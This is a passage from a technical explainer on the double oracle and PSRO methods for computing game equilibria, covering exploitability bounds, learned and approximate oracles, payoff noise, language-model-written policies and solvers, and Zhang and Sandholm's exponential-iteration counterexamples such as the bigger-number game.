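The results with neural networks were mixed. On Leduc, anytime PSRO was only competitive with PSRO, but its exploitability fluctuated much less. It did better on Goofspiel, a bidding game played with 13 cards. The difference was clearest in a game where players move around a hilly landscape. PSRO's exploitability rose many times and took about five million episodes of training to get back to the level of a random starting policy, while anytime PSRO's stayed lower throughout. For Goofspiel and the hill-climbing game, the researchers had to estimate exploitability by training new opponents against the mixtures. These opponents may miss weaknesses, so the true exploitability could be higher for both methods.

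Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles*, report an objection to such comparisons. Population exploitability falls under any meta-strategy solver, so this is no argument for using the least exploitable mixture to generate new strategies. In the three-action game, for example, ordinary and anytime double oracle build the same populations, and the whole improvement from 10 to 10/11 comes from reporting a different mixture. A user could run ordinary double oracle and compute the least exploitable mixture once, when time runs out. Finding out whether anytime PSRO also discovers better strategies would require comparing the population exploitability of both methods. Zhang and colleagues raise a related concern that anytime PSRO still responds to one mixture without checking how much the new strategy improves the population.

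*Self-Play PSRO* keeps the least exploitable mixture, but each player adds to the population both a best response and the average of a strategy that changes throughout training. This average can be a mixture, so it can be closer to an equilibrium strategy than a pure best response can. On Leduc hold'em and small versions of other games, *Self-Play PSRO* reports much lower exploitability than either PSRO or anytime PSRO.

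### Games with infinitely many strategies

The proof that the algorithm stops relies on counting strategies, so it fails when a strategy is a continuous quantity, such as a price or a share of an army. The certificate still works. In one such game, the row player picks x and the column player picks y, both between −1 and 1, and the row player receives 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y. If the column player chooses 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22, the row player's expected payoff is 0.8x − 2x² − 0.56, which is highest at x = 0.2, where it is −0.48. If the row player picks x = 0.2, the payoff is −0.08 − 0.4y², which is lowest at y = 1 and y = −1, where it is also −0.48. The bounds meet, so this pair of strategies is an equilibrium even though each player has infinitely many alternatives.

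Adam and colleagues proved that the algorithm also converges in such games if the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are closed and bounded. For any ε above 0, it stops at an ε-Nash equilibrium after finitely many iterations.

Since the payoff is continuous, there is a distance δ such that moving a strategy by less than δ never changes its payoff by more than ε/2. A new best response within δ of a strategy already in the population can therefore gain at most ε/2. So while the gap exceeds ε, at least one player must be adding a strategy at least δ from all of that player's earlier ones. A bounded set has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the gap must fall to ε or below after finitely many iterations.

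But the number of points can be enormous. With δ = 0.01, 101 points fit in the interval from 0 to 1, but at least 10²⁰ fit in a ten-dimensional cube. Adam and colleagues leave the actual speed of convergence as an open problem. In their experiments, the algorithm was faster than fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play.

If ε = 0, the run may never end, and the mixtures may not converge. Adam and colleagues take a game where the run never ends and give the row player a second copy of every strategy. The oracle may then alternate between originals and copies forever. Even so, some subsequence of the mixtures converges, and the limit of any convergent subsequence is an equilibrium.

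The proof requires payoffs to be continuous. In the classic Colonel Blotto game, two commanders divide their armies between several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. Sending slightly more troops can turn a defeat into a victory, so two almost identical strategies can have very different payoffs. Adam and colleagues studied a version in which the result on each battlefield changes gradually with the difference in forces. With three battlefields, the algorithm converged much faster when it started from the three strategies that each send the whole army to one battlefield than when it started from a random allocation.

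### More players, or interests that are not opposed

In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not be the other's loss. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (Kroupa and Votroubek, 2021) extends the method to such games and to any number of players, with one oracle for each. Much of the proof still applies. If no player's best response improves on the metagame equilibrium, it is also an equilibrium of the full game, and in a finite game the players eventually run out of strategies to add. But the game has no single value for the bounds to enclose, so the stopping test has to check each player's gain separately.

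Solving the metagame also becomes much harder. For two-player general-sum games, finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) describes PPAD as a class of problems that are guaranteed to have a solution by a parity or fixed-point argument but have no known efficient algorithm. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts that finding an exact equilibrium with three players is complete for FIXP, a class of exact fixed-point problems.

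Making the payoffs add up to zero does not help if there are more than two players, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game when we add a player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the total of the other two. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete even for two teams of two with exactly opposed interests, when the required precision becomes finer as the game grows.

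These are worst-case results, and small metagames may still be manageable. Kroupa and Votroubek tested 100 randomly generated five-player games in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from games with the other players, and all the payoffs add up to zero. Their algorithm needed about five iterations and 0.78 seconds on average to get within 0.01 of an equilibrium. For finite three-player games with random payoffs, they used solvers from Gambit, a standard game theory library. The solvers sometimes returned no answer or looped endlessly.

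Even a correct equilibrium offers less protection than in a two-player zero-sum game, as the example of the couple choosing a film showed. The algorithm may also stop at an equilibrium with poor payoffs. Suppose two players each choose left or right. Both receive 1 if they both choose left, 10 if they both choose right, and 0 otherwise. If both start with left, the best response to left is left, so the algorithm stops after one iteration. Both choosing left is a true equilibrium, but the algorithm never reaches the better one, where both choose right.

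Some researchers therefore aim for a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of strategies from a known distribution and privately tells each player their part, and no player can gain by disobeying. Bighashdel and colleagues describe joint PSRO, a version of PSRO that uses such equilibria in the metagame and converges to one in the full game. An algorithm can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time when the payoff table is available, as it is for a metagame, but finding one in the full game may still be hard. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that even approximating one is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where linear constraints describe the players' options and the number of pure strategies can be exponential in the size of that description.

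## What changes when best responses are learned by training?

The guarantees so far rely on oracles that find true best responses. In a large game with hidden information, computing one may be impractical. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaced the exact oracle with reinforcement learning and called the result policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Methods inspired by PSRO have since played the video game StarCraft and Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the board game Stratego.

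### The PSRO loop

For two players, the method works as follows.

1. Give each player one policy, such as one that picks its actions at random.
2. Play each of one player's policies against each of the other's many times, and enter the average payoffs in a table. This table is the metagame, with estimated payoffs in place of exact ones.
3. Pass the table to a meta-strategy solver, which returns a mixture over each population.
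4. For each player, train a new policy against the opponent's mixture. Before each training episode, the program draws one opponent policy from the mixture and keeps it fixed for the episode.
5. Add the new policies to the populations, simulate the missing entries of the table and go back to step 3. Stop when the budget runs out or the new policies no longer earn more than the current mixtures.

When two policies learn at the same time, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. Fixing the opponent's mixture gives the learner a stable problem, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as the oracle.

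The learner doesn't know which opponent policy the program has drawn, but it can often work this out during the episode. Suppose the game is many rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the mixture contains one policy that always plays rock and one that always plays paper. A good response uses the first round to identify the opponent's policy, then plays paper against rock or scissors against paper. The learner therefore needs memory of earlier play. Lanctot and colleagues used recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

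### One loop, several algorithms

Double oracle always responds to a meta-Nash equilibrium. PSRO lets the user choose the solver, and some choices reproduce older algorithms:

| Opponent mixture that the solver returns | Resulting algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of the metagame | Double oracle |
| Equal probability on every policy so far | Fictitious play |
| Only the latest policy | Iterated best response |
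| Only the opponent policy still in training | Independent reinforcement learning |

Iterated best response can cycle forever, as in the four-action game. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, avoids this by having each player respond to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to an equilibrium, though sometimes slowly.

The two solvers behave differently in the four-action game. When both players start with rock, double oracle adds paper and then scissors. Fictitious play adds paper three times before it can add scissors. Its second response, for example, is to half rock and half paper, against which paper earns 1 and scissors earns 0. Paper and scissors tie on the fourth response, so fictitious play first adds scissors on the fourth or fifth response, depending on how the tie is broken.

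The repeated copies of paper are necessary. If the program stored paper only once, the mixture would stay at half rock and half paper, and the response would always be paper.

Lanctot and colleagues saw a weakness in responding to a Nash equilibrium as well. An equilibrium may give some policies zero probability, so the learner never practises against them and may do badly if it meets them. They therefore introduced projected replicator dynamics, a solver that keeps every policy in use. It starts from the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. If x and y are the two players' mixtures and A is the first player's payoff table, the probability xₖ of policy k changes at the rate

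dxₖ/dt = xₖ[(Ay)ₖ − xᵀAy].

The bracket is the payoff of policy k minus the average payoff of the mixture, so policies that do better than average become more likely. The solver follows this equation in small steps. If a step takes any probability below a set minimum, the solver moves to the nearest mixture where every probability is at least that minimum. With four policies and an exploration setting of 0.4, the minimum is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

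AlphaRank is another solver, intended mainly for games with many players. It models a long process in which players keep switching between policies, usually to ones that do better, and ranks the policies by how often the process visits them. According to Bighashdel and colleagues' survey, AlphaRank is appealing because it gives a unique answer and is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium in such games. However, the number of policy combinations the process can visit still grows exponentially with the number of players. All these solvers use only the payoffs in the metagame, which Zhang and colleagues identify as a limitation.

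### Overfitting to a training partner

Two policies trained together by independent reinforcement learning can become so specialized to each other that they perform badly with other policies. In their 2017 experiments, Lanctot and colleagues measured this by repeating the same training with different random seeds. They then paired the first player's policy from one run with the second player's policy from another, and compared the total reward over 100 episodes with that of the original pairs.

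The main test was a laser-tag game. Two players move around a grid and see only the area near them, mostly in front. Hitting the opponent twice with a light beam earns one point and sends the opponent back to a starting position. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together earned 30.44 points per episode on average, while pairs that had not earned 20.03, a loss of 34%. On the map with the largest loss, the average fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 72%. In two other games, gathering apples and reaching destinations, the loss was at most about 2%, presumably because the players had less need to adapt to each other.

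Deep cognitive hierarchies is a parallel version of PSRO that fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once, each against a mixture of the opponent's policies at the same level or below. In tests with ten levels, the loss fell from 34% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the hardest. On the hardest map, the original pairs' earnings fell slightly, from 20.15 to 18.72, but those of mixed pairs rose from 5.71 to 15.90. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels, since the loss was already 25% with three levels and 16% with five.

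These results concern robustness to unfamiliar partners, not exploitability. The measure adds the two players' rewards together, and the game is not zero-sum because the player who is hit loses no points.

Lanctot and colleagues measured exploitability in Leduc hold'em, comparing PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play, a form of fictitious play that uses neural networks. The exploitability of PSRO and its parallel version fell faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. The researchers suggest that this is because neural fictitious self-play learns an average action for each situation, while PSRO mixes only between complete policies. However, PSRO and its parallel version won more against a set of fixed opponents.

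### What is left of the guarantee

Suppose an oracle is not exact but always comes within δ of the best possible payoff. Let (p, q) be the current pair of mixtures, m its payoff, and u the most that any strategy can earn against q. The row player's oracle returns a policy x that earns at least u − δ. If x gains no more than ε over the current mixture, it earns at most m + ε. Therefore

u − δ ≤ payoff of x against q ≤ m + ε, which gives u − m ≤ ε + δ.

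The same argument applies to the column player, so the exploitability of (p, q) is at most ε + δ. For example, if neither trained policy gains more than 0.02 and both are within 0.05 of optimal, exploitability is at most 0.07. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) also analyses approximate best responses, but for its own variant of double oracle, in which each player adjusts their mixture with a no-regret algorithm.

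This bound holds for any solver. But the proof that the algorithm must stop requires every improving policy to be new, which is guaranteed only when the solver returns a meta-Nash equilibrium. In the fictitious play example, paper beat the mixture of rock and paper on average, even though paper was already in the population.

A trained policy usually assigns a probability to each action, so even a finite game has infinitely many possible policies. But small changes in these probabilities cause only small changes in payoff. The argument Adam and colleagues used for continuous games therefore still applies, and only finitely many additions can each gain more than ε.

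### Why a failed search proves nothing

The user can measure ε but usually does not know δ. In the three-action game where B beats A by 1 and C beats B by 10, the meta-Nash equilibrium is (B, B) when the populations contain only A and B. If training never discovers C, the best policy it can return is B, with a gain of 0. The measured ε is then 0, but δ and the exploitability are both 10.

In Zhang and Sandholm's guessing game, training can easily miss a perfect response. Suppose the opponent always plays the same string of 30 bits, and the guesser receives 1 for matching the whole string and 0 otherwise. An exact oracle, given the opponent's policy, can copy the string. A learner that guesses at random and learns only from its payoff has a chance of one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, of receiving a reward in any episode. Over 10,000 episodes, its chance of ever receiving one is about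 1 in 100,000, so it will almost certainly find no improvement.

If training finds a policy that beats the mixture, the mixture is exploitable by at least that policy's winning margin. Trained opponents therefore give a lower bound on exploitability but no upper bound. When the search fails, Bighashdel and colleagues call the mixture a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, meaning that the search found no policy that beats it with the resources available. More training runs with more episodes make the test harder to pass, but passing it doesn't prove that the mixture is an equilibrium unless something else is known about how good the learner is. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and does not guarantee a good response, especially in complex tasks.

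Bighashdel and colleagues report a weaker, long-run guarantee that PSRO with a Nash solver converges to an equilibrium in a finite game if each search has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. But this chance can be tiny, as in the guessing game, and when a search finds nothing, the user cannot tell whether the process has finished or the search missed an improvement.

### Noise in the payoff table

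Simulation adds another error. Suppose every estimated payoff, including the payoff of the new policy against the mixture, is within η of its true value. The estimate for the new policy may be too low by η and the estimate for the current mixture too high by η, so the true gain can exceed the measured gain by 2η. The bound on exploitability becomes

ε + δ + 2η.

Reducing η takes many games. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and each player has 100 policies, so the table has 10,000 entries. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 10,300 games per entry, or 103 million in total, are enough for 95% confidence that every entry is within 0.05 of its true value. With 1,000 games per entry, the same calculation gives an error bound of 0.16.

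In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019), Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues used this kind of bound to prove that, with high probability, approximate equilibria of the estimated game are approximate equilibria of the true one. They found that Hoeffding's bound becomes impractical as the game grows, so they also used a measure that adapts to the data. In tests on artificial games, the estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicted. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) reduces the error by keeping part of the game tree in the model instead of a single payoff for each pair of policies. Data about a chance event, such as a card deal, can then help estimate several payoffs at once.

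### Two growing costs

Each iteration of PSRO needs a training run for every player and payoffs for every new combination of policies. With n players and M policies each, the payoff table has Mⁿ entries, of which the latest iteration added Mⁿ − (M − 1)ⁿ.

*Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four players with ten policies each. The latest iteration adds 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 policy combinations, which take about 3.4 million games to simulate at 1,000 games each. Training one response takes only around 10,000 games. The imbalance is smaller with two players, but it still grows as the run continues. When each population goes from 99 to 100 policies, the 199 new pairs take 199,000 games to simulate, compared with about 20,000 to train both responses.

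### Training several responses from the same data

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number of games needed for training. In ordinary PSRO, the games that train one player's response don't help train the other players' responses. In joint-experience best response, the program records games in which all players use their current mixtures, then trains every player's response on that same record.

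The weakness is that the recording shows only what the current mixtures do. In the three-action game, if the populations contain A and B, nobody plays C, so the data contain no evidence that C beats B by 10. The researchers tested three remedies:

- The conservative version copies the current mixture wherever there is too little data. This prevents large mistakes but also prevents the learner from discovering much.
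- The exploratory version replaces some of the recorded actions with others, chosen either at random or by the response that is being trained.
- The hybrid version runs ordinary separate training every few iterations.

In Kuhn poker, a very small game, even the version without remedies stayed close to PSRO. In Leduc hold'em, that version stopped improving while PSRO continued. Exploration guided by the response being trained brought exploitability close to PSRO's after 100 iterations, with 1 million training episodes instead of 2 million. Adding separate training every tenth iteration closed the remaining gap and took another 100,000 episodes. Guided exploration also did about as well as PSRO in three continuous movement games, although exploitability there could only be estimated by training new opponents.

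The paper proves a bound for the exploratory version in two-player zero-sum games. If the players explore at rate λ, payoffs span a range R, and each response is within δ of optimal against the exploring opponent, the final mixtures form a (δ + 2Rλ)-Nash equilibrium. However, guided exploration worked best at λ = 0.5, where the bound is δ + R, which is uninformative because no player can gain more than R. The proof also assumes that exploring at rate λ changes any payoff by an amount proportional to λ. That is true if a player decides once per game whether to explore, but in this method players decide separately at each move. At a rate of 0.1, a player with ten moves has a 65% chance of exploring at least once. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the bound is.

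### Skipping the payoff simulations

Joint experience does not reduce the number of games needed for the payoff table, but Liu and colleagues avoid those games by using the results of training games instead. McAleer and colleagues' Anytime PSRO already does this when it adjusts the opponent's mixture during training. Liu and colleagues also limit the population with what they call a dynamic window, in which each new policy replaces an old one once the window is full.

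To decide which policy to remove, the program keeps a payoff table from the training results. The table is inaccurate because the learner's early results understate how well the finished policy would do. The program finds an equilibrium of this table and sets aside the policies in its support as a group, then repeats this with the remaining policies until none are left. From the last group, it removes the policy with the lowest probability. This is safer than removing the policy with the lowest average payoff, which might be the only one that beats a strong opponent.

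PSRO took 2.58 times as long as the new method in Leduc hold'em, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. The new method was also less exploitable than the others in both two-player games, though only slightly in Leduc. In the three-player game, the comparison used a skill rating because exploitability would have taken too much computation.

However, removing policies weakens the theoretical guarantees. Population exploitability can rise again, and the program may repeatedly find and discard the same policy. The window may also be too small to hold an equilibrium. In the four-action game, for example, the only equilibrium uses three actions, so a window of two cannot hold it. Liu and colleagues found that a window of 30 worked well in their games, but the right size for a larger game is unknown. Choosing the final mixture is also harder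 without an accurate payoff table.

### Policies written as code

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that writes each policy as a computer program. The prompt contains the game's rules and either the opponents' source code or a summary of what their programs do. In the simplest version, the model writes one program. In the second, the model revises its program up to ten times if the program loses to the current mixture. The third uses AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies many programs and favours those with the highest scores.

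The researchers ran 20 iterations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. In one test, the resulting mixtures played 100-hand matches of Leduc hold'em against three fixed opponents: a near-equilibrium strategy, one that calls whenever possible, and one that folds whenever possible.

| Method | Average result per match | Largest average loss to any opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Code with AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
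| Code with revisions | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Code without revisions | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with a neural network | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The programs also did much better than PSRO with a neural network in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs. The AlphaEvolve version lost by 25 points on average to its worst opponent, while PSRO lost by 423. Without information about the opponents, the language model wrote programs that won easily on average but lost by 614 points to their worst opponent.

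People can read these programs and check what they do. One of the best poker programs, for example, estimates how often its opponent folds and uses this to calculate whether to bluff. But the largest loss to a fixed set of opponents is only a lower bound on exploitability, because an opponent outside the set might win more. The revision procedure also stops as soon as a program no longer loses to the mixture, so it does not keep searching for the best response. The model's training data probably included text about both games. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle games with much more complex observations, such as Stratego.

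Other researchers have used the PSRO loop to produce code. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes both the policies and the environments that test them. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) uses the loop to search for problem-solving heuristics.

### Solvers discovered by a language model

A language model can also design the meta-strategy solver. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the code of two solvers, one that chooses the mixture for training responses and one that chooses the mixture to report. Each candidate's score depended on exploitability after 100 iterations in four small games. The researchers then tested the best candidate on 14 other games.

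The search produced a complicated solver called SHOR-PSRO. Its main component is a form of regret matching, a procedure that makes a policy more likely if the player would have earned more by using it all along. The solver blends the result with a mixture concentrated on the best single policies, and changes the blend over time. The researchers removed these parts one by one and found that regret matching accounted for most of the solver's performance. Removing the blend or its schedule slightly improved the results on the 14 test games, which suggests that the search had fitted these features to the four training games.

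They therefore wrote a simpler solver, PM-PSRO. It compares each policy's payoff with the plain average over the population, rather than with the payoff of the current mixture as in ordinary regret matching. It adds up these differences over many steps and gives each policy with a positive total a probability proportional to that total. The final mixture is the average over all the steps, and the number of steps grows with the size of the metagame. On the test games, PM-PSRO was typically about 13% less exploitable than the complicated version. Compared with standard solvers, including Nash, uniform, AlphaRank and projected replicator dynamics, both new solvers ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 12.

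These experiments used exact best responses and exact payoffs, which separates the effect of the solver from errors in training and simulation. They don't show whether the advantage holds when both are approximate. The games had fewer than 350,000 information sets, and the solvers came from a single run of the search. Li and colleagues don't prove that either solver converges to an equilibrium.

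## How can the method need exponentially many iterations?

The proof that the double oracle algorithm terminates does not rule out its adding every pure strategy in the game first. Zhang and Sandholm constructed games with short descriptions in which it adds a large share of the pure strategies. The original algorithm therefore cannot be guaranteed to finish every game in time polynomial in the length of the game's description. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed it among methods with no bound on their rate of convergence.

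### What "exponential" is measured against

If each player has N pure strategies and starts with one, the stopping proof allows at most 2N − 1 iterations, so the number of iterations is never exponential in the size of the matrix. Zhang and colleagues also measure iterations this way. They prove that, for any solver that sees only the metagame's payoffs, there is an N × N game where the method either adds every strategy or fails to reach an equilibrium.

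Zhang and Sandholm instead measure a game's size by the number of states in its description as a partially observable stochastic game. In the guessing game described earlier, where one player picks a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it, this number is proportional to k, but each player has 2ᵏ policies. If a run must add a fixed share of these policies, the number of iterations is exponential in the size of the description but only linear in the size of the matrix.

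The double oracle algorithm uses only payoffs and best responses, so it runs the same way whether the game is written as a matrix or as a set of states. Zhang and Sandholm can therefore begin their proofs with a matrix game that takes the algorithm many iterations, then find a short description of the same game.

In these games, no state can occur twice in one play, and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. These restrictions strengthen the lower bound, because it also holds for any broader class that contains these games.

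### The string-guessing game

Zhang and Sandholm's Theorem 3.1 uses the guessing game itself. The picker now receives 1 if the strings differ and −1 if they match. There are n = 2ᵏ possible strings.

In the only equilibrium, both players make every string equally likely. If the picker uses string i with probability pᵢ, the guesser's best response is the most likely string, which gives the picker a payoff of 1 − 2 max pᵢ. The picker can maximize this payoff only by setting every pᵢ to 1/n. Similarly, if the guesser uses string i with probability qᵢ, the picker's best response is the least likely string, which earns the picker 1 − 2 min qᵢ. The guesser can minimize this payoff only by setting every qᵢ to 1/n.

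Both equilibrium mixtures therefore have a support of 2ᵏ strings. A population starts with one string and gains at most one per iteration, so the algorithm needs at least 2ᵏ iterations to reach the equilibrium, whatever the starting strategy or tie-breaking rule. With 30 bits, it takes more than a billion iterations.

This way of deriving an iteration count from the size of a support is older than the double oracle method. Klein and Young's *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* applies it to a family of linear programming methods that includes Benders' decomposition.

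### Why the guessing game is a weak counterexample

A user who accepts a small error does not have to wait nearly as long. Suppose both players start with the same string, and the program adds a response only if it improves a player's payoff. With two bits, and so four strings, the run is:

| Iteration | Picker's strings | Guesser's strings | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
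| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the odd iterations, both players have the same t strings and play them equally often. The picker earns 1 − 2/t. A new string would earn the picker 1, a gain of 2/t, because the guesser never guesses it. (Zhang and Sandholm give the error as 1/t, but with payoffs of 1 and −1 it is 2/t.) In the even iterations, the picker has a string that the guesser lacks and plays it every time. The guesser can gain 2 by guessing that string, and adds it to its population.

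The algorithm reaches an exploitability of 2/t after 2t − 1 iterations. For an error of 0.01, it needs 200 strings per player and 399 iterations, whether the strings have 30 bits or 300. The number of iterations grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the accepted error, so it is exponential in the number of bits k only if ε is exponentially small. With 30 bits, exploitability is already about two billionths when one string is missing.

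The 1/ε rate depends on the program ignoring responses that gain nothing. In iteration 2, the picker already earns the maximum of 1, but a string that neither player has yet would also earn 1. If the oracle returns such a string every time and the program adds it, the picker always stays one string ahead. The exploitability of the meta-Nash equilibrium then remains at 2 until the picker runs out of strings. The populations are still good, since a picker with t strings could guarantee 1 − 2/t by playing them all equally often.

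The example's other weakness is that its equilibrium mixes all 2ᵏ pure policies. Any method that returns an exact equilibrium as a list of pure policies would have to list all of them, so the example does not reveal a fault in how double oracle searches. The same equilibrium has a very short description if policies can be random, because each player can flip a fair coin for every bit.

An approximate equilibrium never needs such a long list in a game with 2ᵏ policies per player. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove this for zero-sum games in general. If the opponent has c pure strategies, a player can get within a fraction ε of the payoff range of the best possible guarantee by playing at most about

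ln(c) / (2ε²)

pure strategies equally often, where a strategy may appear more than once. To prove this, they draw that many strategies at random from an optimal mixture. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a particular reply does much better against this sample than against the optimal mixture. With slightly more than ln(c)/(2ε²) draws, the probability is less than 1/c. The expected number of replies that do much better is then less than one, so at least one possible sample has none.

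With c = 2ᵏ, the logarithm grows in proportion to k. At an error of 5% of the payoff range, 2,773 strategies are enough for 20 bits and 5,546 for 40 bits, while the number of possible strings rises from about a million to a trillion. Support size therefore cannot explain exponentially slow convergence to a fixed error in such a game. A stronger counterexample needs a small equilibrium that double oracle takes a long time to find.

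### The bigger-number game

Zhang and Sandholm's Theorem 3.2 provides one. Two players each choose a whole number from 0 to n − 1 at the same moment. Equal numbers score 0. Otherwise the higher number wins 1 from the lower, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. For n = 4, the payoffs to the row player are:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| **1** | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
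| **2** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The definition of the games requires payoffs between −1 and 1, so all the payoffs here must be halved. This halves every gain but does not change the equilibria or the best responses. The calculations below use the whole numbers because they are easier to follow.

**In the only equilibrium, both players choose the top number, n − 1.** The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and an equilibrium mixture must keep the opponent's average payoff at or below 0. The number n − 1 ties with itself and beats every lower number. If a mixture gives any probability to a lower number, an opponent who plays n − 1 earns more than 0 on average, so an equilibrium mixture must put all its probability on n − 1. When both players do this, neither can gain by switching, because any lower number loses. Because the numbers start at 0, this equilibrium is (n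 − 1, n − 1), although Zhang and Sandholm write it as (n, n).

**A best response goes at most one step higher.** Let M be the highest number in the opponent's mixture q, and suppose M is below n − 1. The number M + 1 beats everything in the mixture and collects the larger prize against M, so it earns

1 + q(M),

which is more than 1. A number of M + 2 or above also beats everything in the mixture, but always by at least two, so it earns exactly 1. It is therefore never a best response. If M is already n − 1, there is no higher number to play.

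Let M now be the highest number in either player's population. Each oracle responds to a mixture of numbers no higher than M, so neither can return a number above M + 1. The highest number therefore rises by at most one per iteration, and the algorithm cannot finish until that number reaches n − 1. The argument works for any mixture over the population, not just a meta-Nash equilibrium.

The larger prize for winning by one slows the algorithm down. Against an opponent who always plays 0, the top number earns 1 and could end the search immediately, but the number 1 earns 2. An oracle has to return the response that earns the most now, so it returns the number 1, which is almost useless for the rest of the run.

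### Eight numbers, from the bottom

With k = 3 bits there are eight numbers, from 000 (0) to 111 (7). If both players start with 0, the run is:

| Iteration | Each player's population | Meta-Nash equilibrium | Best response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (001) | 2 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 (010) | 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 3 (011) | 2 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 4 (100) | 2 |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 5 (101) | 2 |
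| 6 | 0 to 5 | 5 | 6 (110) | 2 |
| 7 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 7 (111) | 2 |
| 8 | 0 to 7 | 7 | 7 (111) | 0 |

Each metagame is a smaller copy of the full game, so both players choose the highest number they have. In iteration 4, for example, both play 3. Against 3, the numbers from 0 to 7 earn −1, −1, −2, 0, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the only best response is 4. In effect, the algorithm counts in binary from 000 to 111.

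Exploitability shows no progress before the last iteration. In each of the first seven iterations, each player can gain 2 by deviating, and the bounds on the value stay at −2 and 2. Both bounds become 0 in the last iteration.

The same pattern holds for any k. Starting from 0, the algorithm takes exactly 2ᵏ iterations. For k = 20, that is 1,048,576 iterations, or about 12 days at one second each. For k = 30, it would take about 34 years.

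Stopping early does not help in this game, even if the user reports the best available mixture. As long as neither player has the top number, every mixture over either population loses more than 1 on average to some reply. In any pair of these mixtures, at least one player earns 0 or less and can gain more than 1 by switching. Population exploitability therefore stays above 1, or above 1/2 with halved payoffs, until a player adds the top number. In the guessing game, exploitability falls steadily.

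### Starting at random

Starting at 0 is the worst case, and starting at the top number ends the run immediately, so Theorem 3.2 assumes that each player's starting number is drawn uniformly at random. Both players start in the lower half with probability 1/4. In that case the algorithm has to climb at least n/2 steps, so the expected number of steps is at least n/8.

An exact calculation gives a higher figure. The larger of two random numbers is on average about two thirds of the way up, which leaves about n/3 steps, or roughly 349,500 iterations for k = 20. The chance that either player starts in the top 1% is only about 2%, and even from the bottom of that range about 10,000 steps remain. Since a run can never have more than 2n − 1 iterations, the expected number grows in proportion to 2ᵏ.

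The lower bound requires PSRO to start from a random pure policy, which Zhang and Sandholm distinguish from a policy that acts at random. PSRO often starts from the second kind, which in this game flips a coin for each bit, so that all n numbers are equally likely. Against this policy, the top number earns exactly 1 on average, because the extra prize for beating n − 2 makes up for the tie with n − 1. Every other number earns less, so both players add the top number immediately and the run ends in iteration 2.

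### How a few states can describe the game

The matrix for the game with k = 20 has about 1.1 trillion entries. To describe the game with few states, Zhang and Sandholm have both players submit their numbers to the game one bit at a time, starting with the most significant. The game processes the two numbers in parallel, and its state records only the information needed to determine the result.

Let D be the difference between the parts of the two numbers read so far, first player minus second. Reading another bit doubles each part and adds the new bit, so the difference becomes

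2D + (first player's bit − second player's bit).

Since the last term is −1, 0 or 1, three facts follow:

- If D is 0, the new difference is −1, 0 or 1.
- If D is 1, the new difference is 1, 2 or 3. It stays at 1 only if the first player's bit is 0 and the second player's is 1.
- If D is 2 or more, the new difference is at least 3, so the first player will certainly win by more than one.

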